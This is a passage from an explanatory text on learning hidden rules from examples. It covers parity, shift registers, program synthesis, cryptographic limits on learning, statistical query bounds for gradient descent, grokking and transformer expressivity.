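At each step, the learner picks a row that it has not picked before and that has a one in the position to be cleared. It then adds this row to every other row with a one there. In the last column, rows B and C give s₂ = 1 and s₅ = 1, and the other rows give 0 for the remaining unknowns, so the hidden positions are 2 and 5.

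For strings of n bits, this takes about n³ elementary operations, or about a million for 100 bits. It covers all 2¹⁰⁰ parities, however many bits each one uses.

The solution is unique only if the examples contain n independent equations. Suppose n is 100. Each random example halves the chance that a given wrong parity fits all the examples so far, so after 110 examples that chance is 2⁻¹¹⁰. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ wrong parities, so the chance that any of them fits all 110 examples is below 2⁻¹⁰, and the solution is unique with probability at least 0.999. With exactly 100 examples, it is unique only about 29% of the time.

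This is roughly twice the 51 examples that are enough for a learner who knows that ten positions are hidden. Elimination cannot use that knowledge, because "exactly ten of the unknowns are 1" is not the kind of equation it solves. After 64 examples, it typically leaves 2³⁶ parities, or about 69 billion. Almost certainly only one of these has ten positions, so a learner with enough time could find it by checking them all. Another 46 examples make this search unnecessary.

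Elimination would thus have found the rule in a fraction of a second from the 200 examples on which XGBoost did no better than chance. It needs correct labels, though, because adding rows also adds up their errors.

### Finding a shift register

A linear feedback shift register produces bits by the same kind of arithmetic. It stores the last L bits, and each new bit is the sum, modulo 2, of the bits at fixed places among them. If L is known, 2L bits of output are enough to find those places. The first L bits fill the register, each of the next L gives a linear equation, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations for the places. *Cryptanalysis of Pseudorandom Generators* applies this to a German message enciphered with a 16-bit register. Guessing that the text starts with "Tref" gives 32 bits of the register's output, and solving the resulting equations shows that each new bit is the sum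 of the bits 2, 3, 5 and 16 places back.

If L is unknown, the learner could try each length in turn. The Berlekamp–Massey algorithm is faster. Elwyn Berlekamp devised it in the 1960s for decoding error-correcting codes, and James Massey showed in 1969 that it finds the shortest register for any sequence. It reads one bit at a time, keeps the shortest register that fits so far and repairs it whenever it predicts wrongly. This is what it does with 100101:

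| Next bit | Prediction | Rule afterwards | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | repeat the last bit | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | always 0 after the first bit | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | unchanged | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | copy the bit three places back | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | unchanged | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | add the bits two and three places back | 3 |

The last repair has to change the rule's prediction for the sixth bit without changing those for the fourth and fifth. The algorithm keeps a record of an earlier rule that failed, in this case "always 0", which predicted the second and third bits correctly but not the fourth. Shifting this record two places along gives the term "the bit two places back". For the sixth bit, that term equals the fourth bit, which is 1, so the prediction changes. For the fourth and fifth bits, it equals the second and third, which are both 0, so those predictions stay the same.

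If a register of length L produces the first n bits correctly but gets the next one wrong, the new register's length is the larger of L and n + 1 − L. The rule in the example has length 3 and is correct after six bits. In general, the algorithm needs 2L bits to find a register of length L, and it takes about L² operations, compared with about L³ for elimination.

Every finite sequence has some register that fits it, so a fit alone is not evidence of a rule. For n random bits, the shortest register that fits has a length of about n/2, and this length keeps growing as more bits arrive. A length that stops growing is evidence of a rule. The linear complexity test, which the Mersenne Twister fails, is based on this. If we take the same binary digit from each number the Mersenne Twister outputs, a register of at most 19,937 bits fits the resulting sequence, so the length stops growing after about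 40,000 numbers.

A fast algorithm doesn't help much if the space it searches contains no short rule for the sequence. In the running sequence, the highest binary digit is always the opposite of what it was 1024 steps earlier, and the shortest register that produces it has length 1025. Berlekamp–Massey therefore needs 2050 numbers to identify that register with certainty, which is more than the whole cycle contains. In the space of LCGs, five numbers were enough to find the complete rule.

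### Building programs from examples

All of these shortcuts depend on the unknown settings entering the equations in a simple way. A program in a general language has no such equations, and changing one symbol can change its output completely. Researchers in program synthesis, who build programs automatically from examples or specifications, have therefore looked for other ways to avoid testing every candidate.

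One way to search the space is to store all the rules that fit the examples in a compact form. Tom Mitchell introduced the name "version space" for this set of rules in the 1970s. Suppose a user wants a spreadsheet to turn "Ada Lovelace" into "Lovelace". The rule might be to print "Lovelace" every time, to copy the second word, to copy the last word or to copy characters 5 to 12. If a second example turns "Augusta Ada King" into "King", only the rule that copies the last word still fits.

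Longer outputs have too many explanations to list. An output of 12 characters splits into consecutive pieces in 2,048 ways, and each piece may have several explanations. But the output has only 78 different pieces, so a synthesiser can store the explanations of each piece once and combine them only when it needs a complete program. For a second example, it builds another such store and keeps only the programs found in both. Sumit Gulwani developed this approach for strings in 2011, and it became the Flash Fill feature of Microsoft Excel. After one or two examples, many programs usually remain, so Flash Fill also ranks them, and this ranking is its inductive bias.

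A second way to shrink the search is to discard formulas that behave the same as one already found. A synthesiser can combine small formulas into larger ones and run each new formula on the examples. In the 16-symbol language, "x", "x plus 0" and "x times 1" always give the same results. The synthesiser needs only one of them, because replacing part of a formula with another part that has the same outputs cannot change the formula's output. For true-or-false formulas and five examples, there are at most 2⁵ = 32 different behaviours, even if the language contains millions of formulas.

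The pruning saves less as examples accumulate, because each new example can double the number of behaviours. It also merges formulas that agree on the examples but differ on other inputs, and the synthesiser usually keeps whichever it built first. If a later example distinguishes the merged formulas, the synthesiser may have to start again.

The third approach is to learn from earlier problems which programs to try first. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* applies this to universal search. The system takes a series of tasks in order and reuses the solutions of earlier tasks when it can. In phase i, it gives each program p up to 2^i·P(p) steps, where the probability P(p) expresses the current bias. With P(p) = 2^−ℓ, the schedule is the same as Levin's.

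Reuse works because it makes the right program shorter. Suppose the learner adds one symbol, G, to the 16-symbol language, to stand for "multiply x by the first number, add the second and reduce modulo 2048". The running rule shrinks from 15 symbols to nine:

293 (separator) 1033 G

Checking all of the roughly 119 billion nine-symbol strings at a billion per second takes two minutes, compared with 37 years for the search in the original language. The extra symbol slows the search for other rules, because it multiplies the number of 15-symbol strings by about 2.5.

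*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) gives a theorem that limits this gain. The logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the number of bits of information that the earlier data contain about the solution, so each bit can at best halve the search time. By a second theorem, this logarithm cannot exceed the length of the shortest program for the process that generates the tasks. Achille and Soatto conclude that a simple world offers less to learn from than a complex one, contrary to the usual reading of Occam's razor. Even so, the second limit allows a speed-up of 2¹⁰⁰ for a process that takes only 100 bits to describe.

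DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, expanded such a library automatically. It repeated three steps. First, it searched for programs that solved a set of tasks, trying the most likely programs first. Second, it looked for fragments that many solutions shared and added them to the language as new functions. Third, it trained a neural network to predict from a task's examples which functions the solution would contain. The training tasks included old ones and new ones made by running random programs from the library. The network's predictions then guided the next round of search. Starting from basic list operations, DreamCoder built functions for filtering a list or finding its largest element, and used these to write a sorting program that would have been far too long to find in the original language.

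The search for common fragments was slow. Stitch, which Matthew Bowers and colleagues released in 2023, did it thousands of times faster. LILO combined Stitch with a language model that wrote candidate programs and gave the new functions readable names. Since then, language models have largely replaced other methods of proposing programs.

In the comparison of methods below, n is the number of bits in a string, L is the length of a program or register, and A is the number of symbols in the alphabet.

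| Method | Space | Examples needed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration by length | programs of up to L symbols | at most about (L·ln A)/ε for error ε, plus a little for confidence | about A^L programs, each run on the examples |
| Levin search | all programs | enough to rule out shorter or faster wrong answers | up to 2^ℓ times that of any solving program of ℓ bits |
| LCG algebra | LCGs with unknown a, c and m | 5 numbers, sometimes a few more | a few dozen arithmetic steps for small moduli |
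| Gaussian elimination | all 2ⁿ parities | n + 10 for 99.9% confidence | about n³ |
| Berlekamp–Massey | shift registers of any length | 2L bits | about L² |
| Version spaces | string programs in a small language | often 1 to 3, with ranking | moderate if the language suits the method |
| Pruning by equivalent behaviour | formulas in a small language | as for enumeration | depends on the number of distinct behaviours |
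| Library learning (DreamCoder) | programs in a language that grows | a few for each of many related tasks | exponential in the length that remains |

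## Rules that no feasible search can find

Euclid's algorithm recovers an LCG, and Gaussian elimination recovers a parity, because simple equations describe both kinds of rule. If the standard assumptions of cryptography are true, no such shortcut exists for some families of short, fast rules.

AES, the encryption standard behind most secure internet traffic, is a plausible example of a rule that no feasible search can find. It uses a secret 128-bit key to turn any 128-bit block into another. Its design is public, so a learner can use the 2¹²⁸ rules defined by the keys as its hypothesis class. The encryptions of two known blocks give the learner 256 bits to check each key against. If a wrong key's outputs are in effect random, that key matches both encryptions with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, and the chance that any wrong key does so is about 2⁻¹²⁸. Two examples are therefore almost certainly enough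 to identify the rule. But trying all the keys at a billion per second would take about 10²² years, and Bogdanov and Rosen's survey *Pseudorandom Functions* reports that years of scrutiny have turned up no significant weakness in AES.

Alan Turing wrote a small program for a computer in Manchester that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another. In 1950, he defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried.

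### Functions that pass for random

In *How to Construct Random Functions* (1984), Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali made the idea precise. A pseudorandom function family has one function F_s for each n-bit key s, and anyone who has s can compute F_s(x) quickly. A tester is given a box that contains either F_s for a random key or a truly random function. It can query the box at any input and can choose each input based on the earlier answers. The family is pseudorandom if no polynomial-time tester accepts the two kinds of box with noticeably different probabilities.

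They build such a family from any pseudorandom generator G that stretches n bits to 2n. Write G₀(s) for the left half of the output and G₁(s) for the right half. The key s sits at the root of a binary tree, and each node passes its left half to one child and its right half to the other. The input gives the path to follow, so that

F_s(010) = G₀(G₁(G₀(s)))

With 128-bit inputs the tree has 2¹²⁸ leaves, yet 128 runs of G are enough to reach any of them.

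The proof replaces the tree's contents with random strings one level at a time, as the earlier proof about next-bit prediction did with bits. If the strings on one level are random, the next level consists of G's outputs on independent random seeds. If no feasible test can distinguish one such output from a random string with an advantage of more than ε, a tester that makes q queries gains an advantage of at most qε at each level, and at most kqε over all k levels. Other researchers later built generators from one-way functions, so pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do.

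### A good predictor would be a test

Suppose a learner sees examples of F_s, which maps k-bit inputs to one-bit outputs, and then correctly predicts the output for a new random input with probability 1/2 + ε. A tester can run this learner on examples from the box, draw one more random input, and accept if the learner's prediction matches the box's answer.

If the box contains F_s, the tester accepts with probability at least 1/2 + ε. If it contains a truly random function, the answer for a new input is a fresh coin toss, so the tester accepts half the time. The one exception is an input that the learner has already asked about. A learner that takes t steps can have asked about at most t of the 2ᵏ inputs, so the tester's advantage is at least

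ε − t/2ᵏ

For a learner that takes a million steps on 128-bit inputs and reaches 51% accuracy, the correction is about 3 × 10⁻³³ and the advantage is almost exactly 1%. A pseudorandom family allows no such advantage, so no efficient learner can predict it even slightly better than chance. This holds however the learner works, because the tester uses only its predictions.

Rules much simpler than AES may also be infeasible to find for a learner that cannot choose its inputs. Bogdanov and Rosen describe a candidate that Avrim Blum, Merrick Furst, Michael Kearns and Richard Lipton proposed. For strings of 1,024 bits, the rule uses two hidden sets of ten positions. The label is the majority value of the bits in the first set, reversed if the second set contains an odd number of ones. There are about 10⁴⁷ such rules, so by the finite-class bound 11,300 random examples are enough for 1% error at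 99% confidence. But the best known algorithms take time that grows faster than any power of the string length.

A learner that could choose its own strings would find this rule easily by flipping one bit at a time. If the two sets don't overlap, flipping a bit in the parity set always changes the label, and flipping one in the majority set changes it about a quarter of the time. Flipping any of the other 1,004 bits never changes the label.

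### Changing the form of the answer does not help

Some hardness results do depend on the form of the answer. Take the rule

(A and B) or (C and D)

Finding a rule of this form that fits given examples is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method would also solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. But the rule is equivalent to

(A or C) and (A or D) and (B or C) and (B or D)

A learner can list every two-part "or" condition, cross out those that are false for at least one positive example, and join the rest with "and". This is fast and predicts well, although the resulting rule may be impossible to write in the original form.

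In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), Kearns and Valiant proved that for several classes, no such change of form can help if certain cryptosystems, including RSA, are secure. In RSA, Alice multiplies two large primes to get N and publishes N with an exponent e. Anyone can encrypt a number x for her by computing xᵉ mod N, but decrypting requires another exponent d, which Alice can work out because she knows the primes. For example, with the small primes 3 and 11, N is 33, and the exponents e = 3 and d = 7 work. Encrypting 4 gives 4³ = 64, which is 31 modulo 33, and decrypting 31 gives 31⁷ mod 33 = 4.

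An eavesdropper, Eve, can encrypt as many numbers as she likes. Encrypting 4 and 5 gives her the pairs 31 → 4 and 26 → 5, which are labelled examples of decryption. A learner that could generalise from such pairs would let her read Alice's mail. Even a weak learner would be enough, because an earlier theorem shows that anyone who can guess whether an encrypted number x is odd noticeably better than half the time can recover all of x.

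Kearns and Valiant then simplify the rule by adding the successive squares of the encrypted number to each example, which Eve can compute herself. For 31 modulo 33, the list begins 31, 4, 16, 25. Because 7 = 1 + 2 + 4, Alice decrypts by multiplying the first three, and 31 × 4 × 16 = 1984 is 4 modulo 33. The hidden rule is now a choice of positions, as in k-parity, except that the learner has to multiply the chosen numbers modulo N. Boolean formulas of moderate size can compute this product, and Kearns and Valiant extend the result to finite automata and to threshold circuits of fixed depth, a simplified kind of neural network. The result holds however the learner writes its rule, because Eve needs only correct predictions.

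However, the hard examples all come from the encrypted numbers. The theorem does not settle whether a learner could learn the same formulas from uniformly random strings.

### Small neural networks

In *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, Daniely and Vardi (2021) obtain results for more ordinary inputs by assuming that a very simple kind of generator, called a local generator, is secure. A local generator has a secret string of n bits and a public list of random groups of k positions. For each group, it applies the same function to the secret bits at those positions and outputs the result. The group size k stays fixed as n grows, and the output is much longer than the secret. One candidate function adds a few of the bits modulo 2, then adds the majority value of the others, also modulo 2.

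For a learner, each group is an input, each output bit is its label and the secret string is the rule. A tester can split the labelled groups into a training set and a test set, train the learner on the first and measure its error on the second. The error is small if the labels came from the generator and large if they were coin tosses. Daniely and Vardi show that small neural networks can compute these labels, so an efficient learner for such networks would break the generator.

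| Network | Inputs | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| two layers, with a number of hidden neurons that grows with n, however slowly | bit strings from an unfavourable source | no efficient learner |
| three layers, nᵋ hidden neurons for any fixed ε > 0 | uniformly random bits, or numbers from a normal distribution | no efficient learner |
| two layers, a fixed number k of hidden neurons | bit strings from an unfavourable source | time at least proportional to n^(βk) |

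The last row depends on a stronger assumption, that the particular function described above is secure. A conjecture by Applebaum and Lovett would allow the constant β to be 1/21. Learning networks with 210 hidden neurons would then take time that grows at least as fast as n¹⁰.

These results hold even if the learner is allowed to return a far larger network, or something that isn't a network at all. But they show only that every efficient learner fails on some small networks, and the proof uses networks whose weights encode a cryptographic secret. The proof gives no reason to think that the networks people want to learn are like this.

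### Parity with some wrong labels

Nobody knows a fast way to learn parity once a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong. In the five-bit problem solved earlier by elimination, the hidden positions were 2 and 5. If somebody had miscopied the label of the string 00101 as "even", the same steps would have given positions 1, 3 and 5. That rule fits all five examples but is wrong on half of all strings.

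A sixth example might reveal a contradiction, but it would not show which label was wrong. The errors also build up quickly as elimination adds rows. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, prove that if each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of s labels is right with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2η)ˢ/2

With 10% noise, this gives:

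| Labels added together | Chance that the sum is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 16 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 50.0007% |

On 100-bit strings, elimination typically adds about 50 of the original labels to determine each position, so its answers are little better than random guesses.

A crude method can still solve problems of this size. About one in 38,000 batches of 100 examples has no wrong labels, and 29% of batches have a unique solution. With enough examples, a learner can therefore run elimination on about 130,000 batches and check each answer against further examples, which takes a few minutes at a billion steps per second. For 1,000 bits, it would need about 2 × 10⁴⁶ batches.

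The running time of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's algorithm grows more slowly because it adds fewer labels together. For 100-bit strings, the algorithm could divide each string into five blocks of 20 bits and draw about 5.2 million examples. It groups the examples that agree on the last block, adds one member of each group to all the others and discards that member, which leaves the last block of every remaining string zero. It then repeats this for the next three blocks. Each round discards at most 2²⁰ examples, about a million, so at least a million strings remain after four rounds, with 1s only in the first block. There is about a 63% chance that at least one of them has a 1 only in position 1. Its label is an estimate of whether position 1 is one of the hidden positions.

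That label is the sum of 16 original labels, so it is right 51.4% of the time. About 20,000 such estimates from fresh examples are enough to decide the answer by majority vote, and repeating the procedure with all the strings shifted gives the other positions. In general, the algorithm's running time and the number of examples it needs are both 2 to the power of a constant times n/log n. Checking every parity needs only a number of examples proportional to n, but there are 2ⁿ parities to check.

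### A generator made from noisy parity

In *Cryptographic Primitives Based on Hard Learning Problems*, Blum, Furst and colleagues use the difficulty of this problem to build a pseudorandom generator. Its output is a list of random strings with their noisy parity labels. Its seed contains the hidden positions, the strings themselves and a compressed record of which labels to reverse. The output is longer than the seed because few labels are reversed, so the record compresses well. At 10% noise, each label adds one bit to the output but takes only 0.469 bits of seed. With 3,000 strings of 1,000 bits, this saves 1,593 bits. Specifying the hidden positions takes 1,000 bits, so the output is 593 bits longer than the seed.

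The security proof shows that anyone who could detect any regularity in the generator's output could find the whole rule. As with Yao's theorem, a successful test yields a program that predicts the labels slightly better than chance. To check whether the rule uses position 7, one replaces that bit with a coin toss in every example and runs the program again. If the rule does not use position 7, the replacement makes no difference and the program still predicts better than chance. If it does, the labels no longer have any connection with the strings, and no program can predict them better than chance. Repeating this for each position recovers the rule.

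Blum, Furst and colleagues also prove more generally that if no efficient learner can predict a randomly chosen function from some class better than chance, then random inputs followed by that function's outputs are pseudorandom.

### More examples in place of more time

In all these cases, a learner with unlimited time could succeed with few examples. A learner with limited time can sometimes succeed too, if it gets more examples. Consider rules on 100 variables that join three "and" conditions with "or". Ignoring constant factors, an unlimited learner needs about 3 × 100 = 300 examples, while the fast method of rewriting the rule needs about 100³, or a million. Decatur, Goldreich and Ron (1997), in *Computational Sample Complexity*, observe that nobody has proved that a fast learner needs the extra examples here. They therefore construct classes for which they can prove it, assuming that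 one-way functions exist.

One construction combines a pseudorandom function with a slow leak of its key. Suppose one input in 10,000 reveals a random bit of a 128-bit key, and the pseudorandom function labels all the others. A learner with unlimited computing time can try every key, so about 135 examples would be enough. A fast learner has to collect all 128 bits from the leaks, which takes about seven million examples on average.

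This simple version does not give a sharp threshold, because a learner that lacked only the last 30 bits could try all billion possibilities and finish early. Decatur and colleagues therefore leak the key in a randomised code from which a small fraction of the symbols reveals nothing, while a large enough fraction reveals everything. Refinements of this construction can make the gap between the two sample sizes almost any factor that grows no faster than some power of n. They also construct classes for which a fast learner needs essentially no extra examples if the labels are correct, but far more if a quarter of them are wrong.

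The order of the examples can also affect whether a fast learner succeeds. Blum, in *Separating Distribution-Free and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain*, uses a one-way function to build an exponentially long sequence of examples. Each example lets a learner compute all the later labels but none of the earlier ones. A learner that draws examples at random soon gets one that comes before most of the others, and can then label those. An opponent who presents the sequence backwards can make any fast learner guess every time. With unlimited time, the learner could predict by majority vote among all the candidate rules that fit the examples so far. Each mistake would eliminate at least half of them, so with 2¹²⁸ candidates it would make at most 128 mistakes.

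### What the theorems assume

All these hardness results assume that one-way functions exist, which is unproved and might be false even if P ≠ NP. The assumptions also differ in strength. A large quantum computer could factor N and so break RSA, but nobody knows how to use one to solve noisy parity quickly.

People trust a particular family mainly because attacks on it have failed, but some attacks do succeed. DES, an earlier encryption standard, has a 56-bit key, so trying every key at a billion per second takes just over two years. Bogdanov and Rosen cite an attack by Matsui that learns DES from 2⁴³ examples by finding approximate parity relations between its inputs and outputs.

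The claim that no efficient learner succeeds on a class of rules is usually a worst-case claim, meaning that each learner fails on at least some of the rules. Blum, Furst and colleagues point out that such a learner could still succeed whenever the input length n is even. Cryptographers need average-case hardness, where a randomly chosen key is almost always safe, and the definition of a pseudorandom function requires this. For noisy parity, the two kinds of hardness coincide, because anyone who can learn a random parity can learn any parity. They add the labels of a second, randomly chosen parity to the labels in the data, learn the combined rule, and then remove the second parity.

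Any single function is still learnable, since a learner could have it built in. Singhal and colleagues' search failed on labels computed with SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, but a learner that happened to try the same computation would have fitted them at once. A hard class can also contain easy rules. The class of short, fast programs includes both AES and the LCG from the running example. If AES is secure, no feasible method can learn every rule in that class from examples, but five numbers are still enough to recover the LCG.

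## Fitting a network by gradient descent to one hidden rule

Gaussian elimination finds a noiseless parity in a fraction of a second, but the same rule is hard for a neural network to learn. A network computes an output from an input using a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, the training program takes a small batch of examples and calculates how the average error on that batch, the loss, would change if each weight moved slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The examples therefore influence the weights only through averages, which contain very little information about a parity.

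The label of a k-parity is statistically independent of any group of fewer than k positions. Any two different parities disagree on half of all strings, so a parity with nine of the ten hidden positions right is only 50% accurate, the same as one with none right.

### The statistical query model

In the 1990s Michael Kearns proposed a model of learners that work only from averages. A statistical query learner submits a function Φ(x, y) of a string and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of Φ over the whole source, to within a tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. For instance, it might ask how often position 7 holds a one while the label is odd. The learner can base each query on earlier answers, but it must cope with any errors within the tolerance. Averaging over roughly 1/τ² random examples is enough to answer a query.

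To see why parity is hard in this model, write the label y as +1 for even and −1 for odd. Any query then splits into two parts:

Φ(x, y) = a(x) + y·g(x)

where g(x) is half the difference between Φ(x, +1) and Φ(x, −1). The average of a(x) is the same whichever parity is hidden, so only the correlation between g and the hidden parity carries information. Different parities have zero correlation with one another, so they behave like perpendicular axes. The squares of g's correlations with all of them add up to at most 1, like the squared coordinates of a vector no longer than 1. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation with g larger than τ. For every other candidate, the average of a(x) is an acceptable answer. If an opponent always gives that answer, each query rules out at most 1/τ² of the N candidates, and the learner needs about τ²·N queries.

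For 10-parity on 100 bits, there are 17.3 trillion candidate rules. With a tolerance of 0.001, each query takes about a million examples to answer and rules out at most a million candidates, so the learner needs about 17 million queries, even though 51 examples are enough to identify the rule.

Gaussian elimination avoids the bound because it adds particular examples together, which is impossible when averaging a function of single examples. The block method of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman is outside the model for the same reason. Averages tolerate noise better than elimination does, because if 10% of the labels are wrong, every correlation with the label only shrinks to 80% of its size.

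### Is SGD a statistical query learner?

The gradient for one weight is a function computed on each example separately, then averaged over a batch. It looks like the answer to a statistical query, with a sampling error of about 1/√B for a batch of B examples.

Singhal and colleagues turn this resemblance into a bound for a simplified SGD, which changes one weight at a time and rounds each example's contribution to b bits. Suppose it reaches an error of at most 25% on every k-parity, in at least five runs out of six. Then it must use on the order of

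√N / 2ᵇ

fresh examples. For 10-parity on 100 bits, √N is about 4.2 million. Ignoring the constant, the bound demands 16,000 examples at 8 bits of precision and only 64 at 16 bits. From about 22 bits upwards it demands less than one example, so it says nothing. It becomes severe again for larger parities. With 50 hidden positions out of 100, it demands almost five billion examples at 16 bits. Singhal and colleagues also trained networks on 10-parity with up to 100,000 examples and got accuracies near chance, but at ordinary precision this bound cannot be the explanation.

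*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that what SGD can learn also depends on the batch size, B, and the precision of the gradients, ρ. In the paper's model, each gradient lies between −1 and 1 and is rounded to a multiple of ρ. If B·ρ² is larger than a constant times the logarithm of the number of steps times the number of weights, SGD can learn only what a statistical query learner can. But if B·ρ is below 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can imitate any learner that works from examples, including Gaussian elimination, with only polynomially more steps. For a batch of 1,000, 13 bits of precision are enough for this. What SGD can learn between these two conditions is still an open question.

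The imitation works because a sufficiently exact average reveals individual examples. In a batch of 1,000, the share of examples with some property is a whole number of thousandths, so an estimate of that share with an error below half a thousandth reveals the exact count. The simulated learner counts how many examples begin with a 1, picks a first digit with probability proportional to its count, and then extends the prefix one digit at a time, using fresh batches. Once exactly one example in a batch matches the prefix, the counts for the remaining positions give the rest of that example.

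The weights store the answers. For example, suppose a model has output 1 − w·Φ(x) and labels of 0 and 1. If the weight w starts at 0, the output is 1 at first, so only examples labelled 0 produce an error. With half the squared error as the loss, one step of size 1 sets w to the batch average of Φ(x), with examples labelled 1 counting as zero. Other parts of the network then use w to select the next query.

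So there is no general theorem that SGD cannot learn parity. But the network in this construction starts with weights that already encode a program such as Gaussian elimination, and Abbe and colleagues say this setup looks nothing like modern deep learning. No single fixed network could learn every rule that some efficient learner can, since that would break standard cryptography. The statistical query bound still holds for every architecture when the gradients are coarse or noisy relative to the batch size. For ordinary networks with random starting weights and high-precision arithmetic, the bound is only a conjecture about how training time should grow, which experiments can test.

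### Small parities and progress that the loss hides

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) ran such experiments for *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. They trained 15 kinds of small network on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits with two, three or four hidden positions. Each training step used a new batch of 1 to 1,024 random strings. A combination of settings passed if, for at least one of four learning rates, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test strings.

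All combinations passed within 100,000 steps. Transformers and the narrowest possible networks also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more. The number of steps grew roughly like n raised to a multiple of k, as the statistical query bound suggests, although nothing in the networks favoured rules with few positions. These problems are very small, though, since four positions out of 30 give 27,405 candidates, which a computer can check one by one almost instantly. The number of steps also grew more steeply on longer strings.

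In most runs, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that SGD was searching at random until it hit on the answer. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any other, but in a million runs none finished unusually early. The training time depended mostly on the starting weights and hardly on which examples arrived. Widening the network should also help a random search in proportion to the added width, but beyond a certain width it brought almost no gain.

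Their explanation is that the gradient contains a trace of the hidden positions. The five-bit problem, whose hidden positions are 2 and 5, is small enough to show this. A single ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If zeros in the string are coded as +1, ones are coded as −1, and all weights start at 1, the neuron is active only on the 16 strings that have more zeros than ones. A position matches the label when it holds a zero and the label is "even", or when it holds a one and the label is "odd". If the loss is minus the label times the output, each weight grows in proportion to how much more often its position matches the label than not within those 16 strings.

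Every position matches in half of the 32 strings. Among the 16 active strings, positions 2 and 5 each match in 11, while positions 1, 3 and 4 each match in only 7. Position 2 matches exactly when position 5 is zero, and zeros are more common in the active strings. Position 1 matches only when positions 1, 2 and 5 contain an even number of ones, a condition that depends on three digits and correlates more weakly with the majority. The first step of SGD therefore raises the weights on the hidden positions and lowers the others.

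This difference shrinks very quickly as the number of hidden positions grows. The table below gives the results of the same calculation for strings of 101 bits. The signal is the size of the average that moves a hidden position's weight, and detecting it takes about 1/signal² examples. The last column shows how many examples are enough to identify the rule with 99% confidence.

| Hidden positions | Signal | Examples to detect it | Examples to identify the rule |
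|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | about 600 | 19 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | about 6 million | 29 |
| 10 | 0.00000005 | about 400 trillion | 51 |

For a fixed k, the signal is about n^(−(k−1)/2) in size. A statistical query with that tolerance can rule out at most about nᵏ⁻¹ candidates, and the gradient amounts to n such queries, one per position. Together they can rule out about nᵏ candidates, which is roughly how many there are. So this first gradient is close to the best the statistical query bound allows.

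Barak and colleagues prove that two-layer ReLU networks can learn any parity with an even number of hidden positions in this way, provided the batches contain on the order of nᵏ·log n strings and the starting weights are all +1 or −1 in a particular arrangement. Ordinary networks trained with small batches also succeeded in the experiments, but they have no proof for that case.

A simplified network explains the long plateau. It divides the string into k blocks with one hidden position each, forms a weighted sum over each block and multiplies the k sums. The gradient for the weight on one hidden position is the product of the weights on the others, so if they all start equal, each weight w grows at the rate wᵏ⁻¹. With k = 3 and a starting value of 1, w reaches 2 after half of the total time, 10 after 90% and 100 after 99%. In a block of 10,000 positions, the other terms add up to random noise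 of about 100, so although w grows from the start, the network's error stays at 49% or more for nearly all of the training time. In ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start. It rose during the plateau, and the way it rose distinguished training on parity from training on random labels.

The result also limits a popular theory of training, which treats a very wide network as a fixed set of features that SGD only reweights. Zhao (2026) remarks in *From Approximation to Emergence* that this theory may explain why wide networks converge without explaining how networks learn features. For parity, any fixed set of features combined with weights of bounded size provably fails on some k-parity, unless the number of features is comparable to the number of candidate rules. The small networks that succeeded must therefore have changed their features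 during training.

### Grokking

A network that gets new strings at every step cannot memorise them. Barak and colleagues also trained networks on fixed sets of far fewer than nᵏ examples, using weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. At some sample sizes, the network fitted all its training examples early but still had high error on new strings, and it learned the rule only much later.

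Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI had named this delay "grokking" in 2022. They trained small transformers on tables of modular arithmetic with some entries missing. For division modulo 97, they trained the network on half of the 9,312 possible problems. It answered nearly all of these correctly within 1,000 steps but took almost a million to do equally well on the other half.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what such a network computes by studying a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. The network represents each number as an angle, like an hour on a clock face with 113 hours, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It does this at several frequencies at once and picks the answer that fits them all. As with parity, the weights that do this developed gradually, well before the sudden jump in accuracy on new problems. Accuracy jumped once weight decay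 had removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the result.

A memorised table and the addition rule both fit the training set perfectly, and weight decay biases training towards whichever fits it with smaller weights.

### What an architecture can express

When training fails, accuracy alone is not enough to determine why. There may be too few examples to identify the rule, SGD may be unable to find the right weights, or there may be no weights that compute the rule. For 10-parity on 100 bits, 51 examples are enough to identify the rule, but finding the right weights with SGD remains a problem.

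Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) study the third in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, for the parity of a whole string. They use average sensitivity, which is the number of positions where flipping the bit changes the answer, averaged over all strings. For parity it is n, the length of the string, because every flip changes the answer. For majority it is only about √n, because a flip changes the answer only when the vote is almost tied.

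The average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer on n-bit strings is provably at most √n times a power of log n. Attention forms weighted averages over the positions of the input. With a single layer, each average is a ratio of two sums to which every bit contributes separately, so the output depends on a fixed number of such sums, however long the string is. Rules of this kind can draw only a limited number of boundaries through the set of strings, and most single-bit flips cross none of them.

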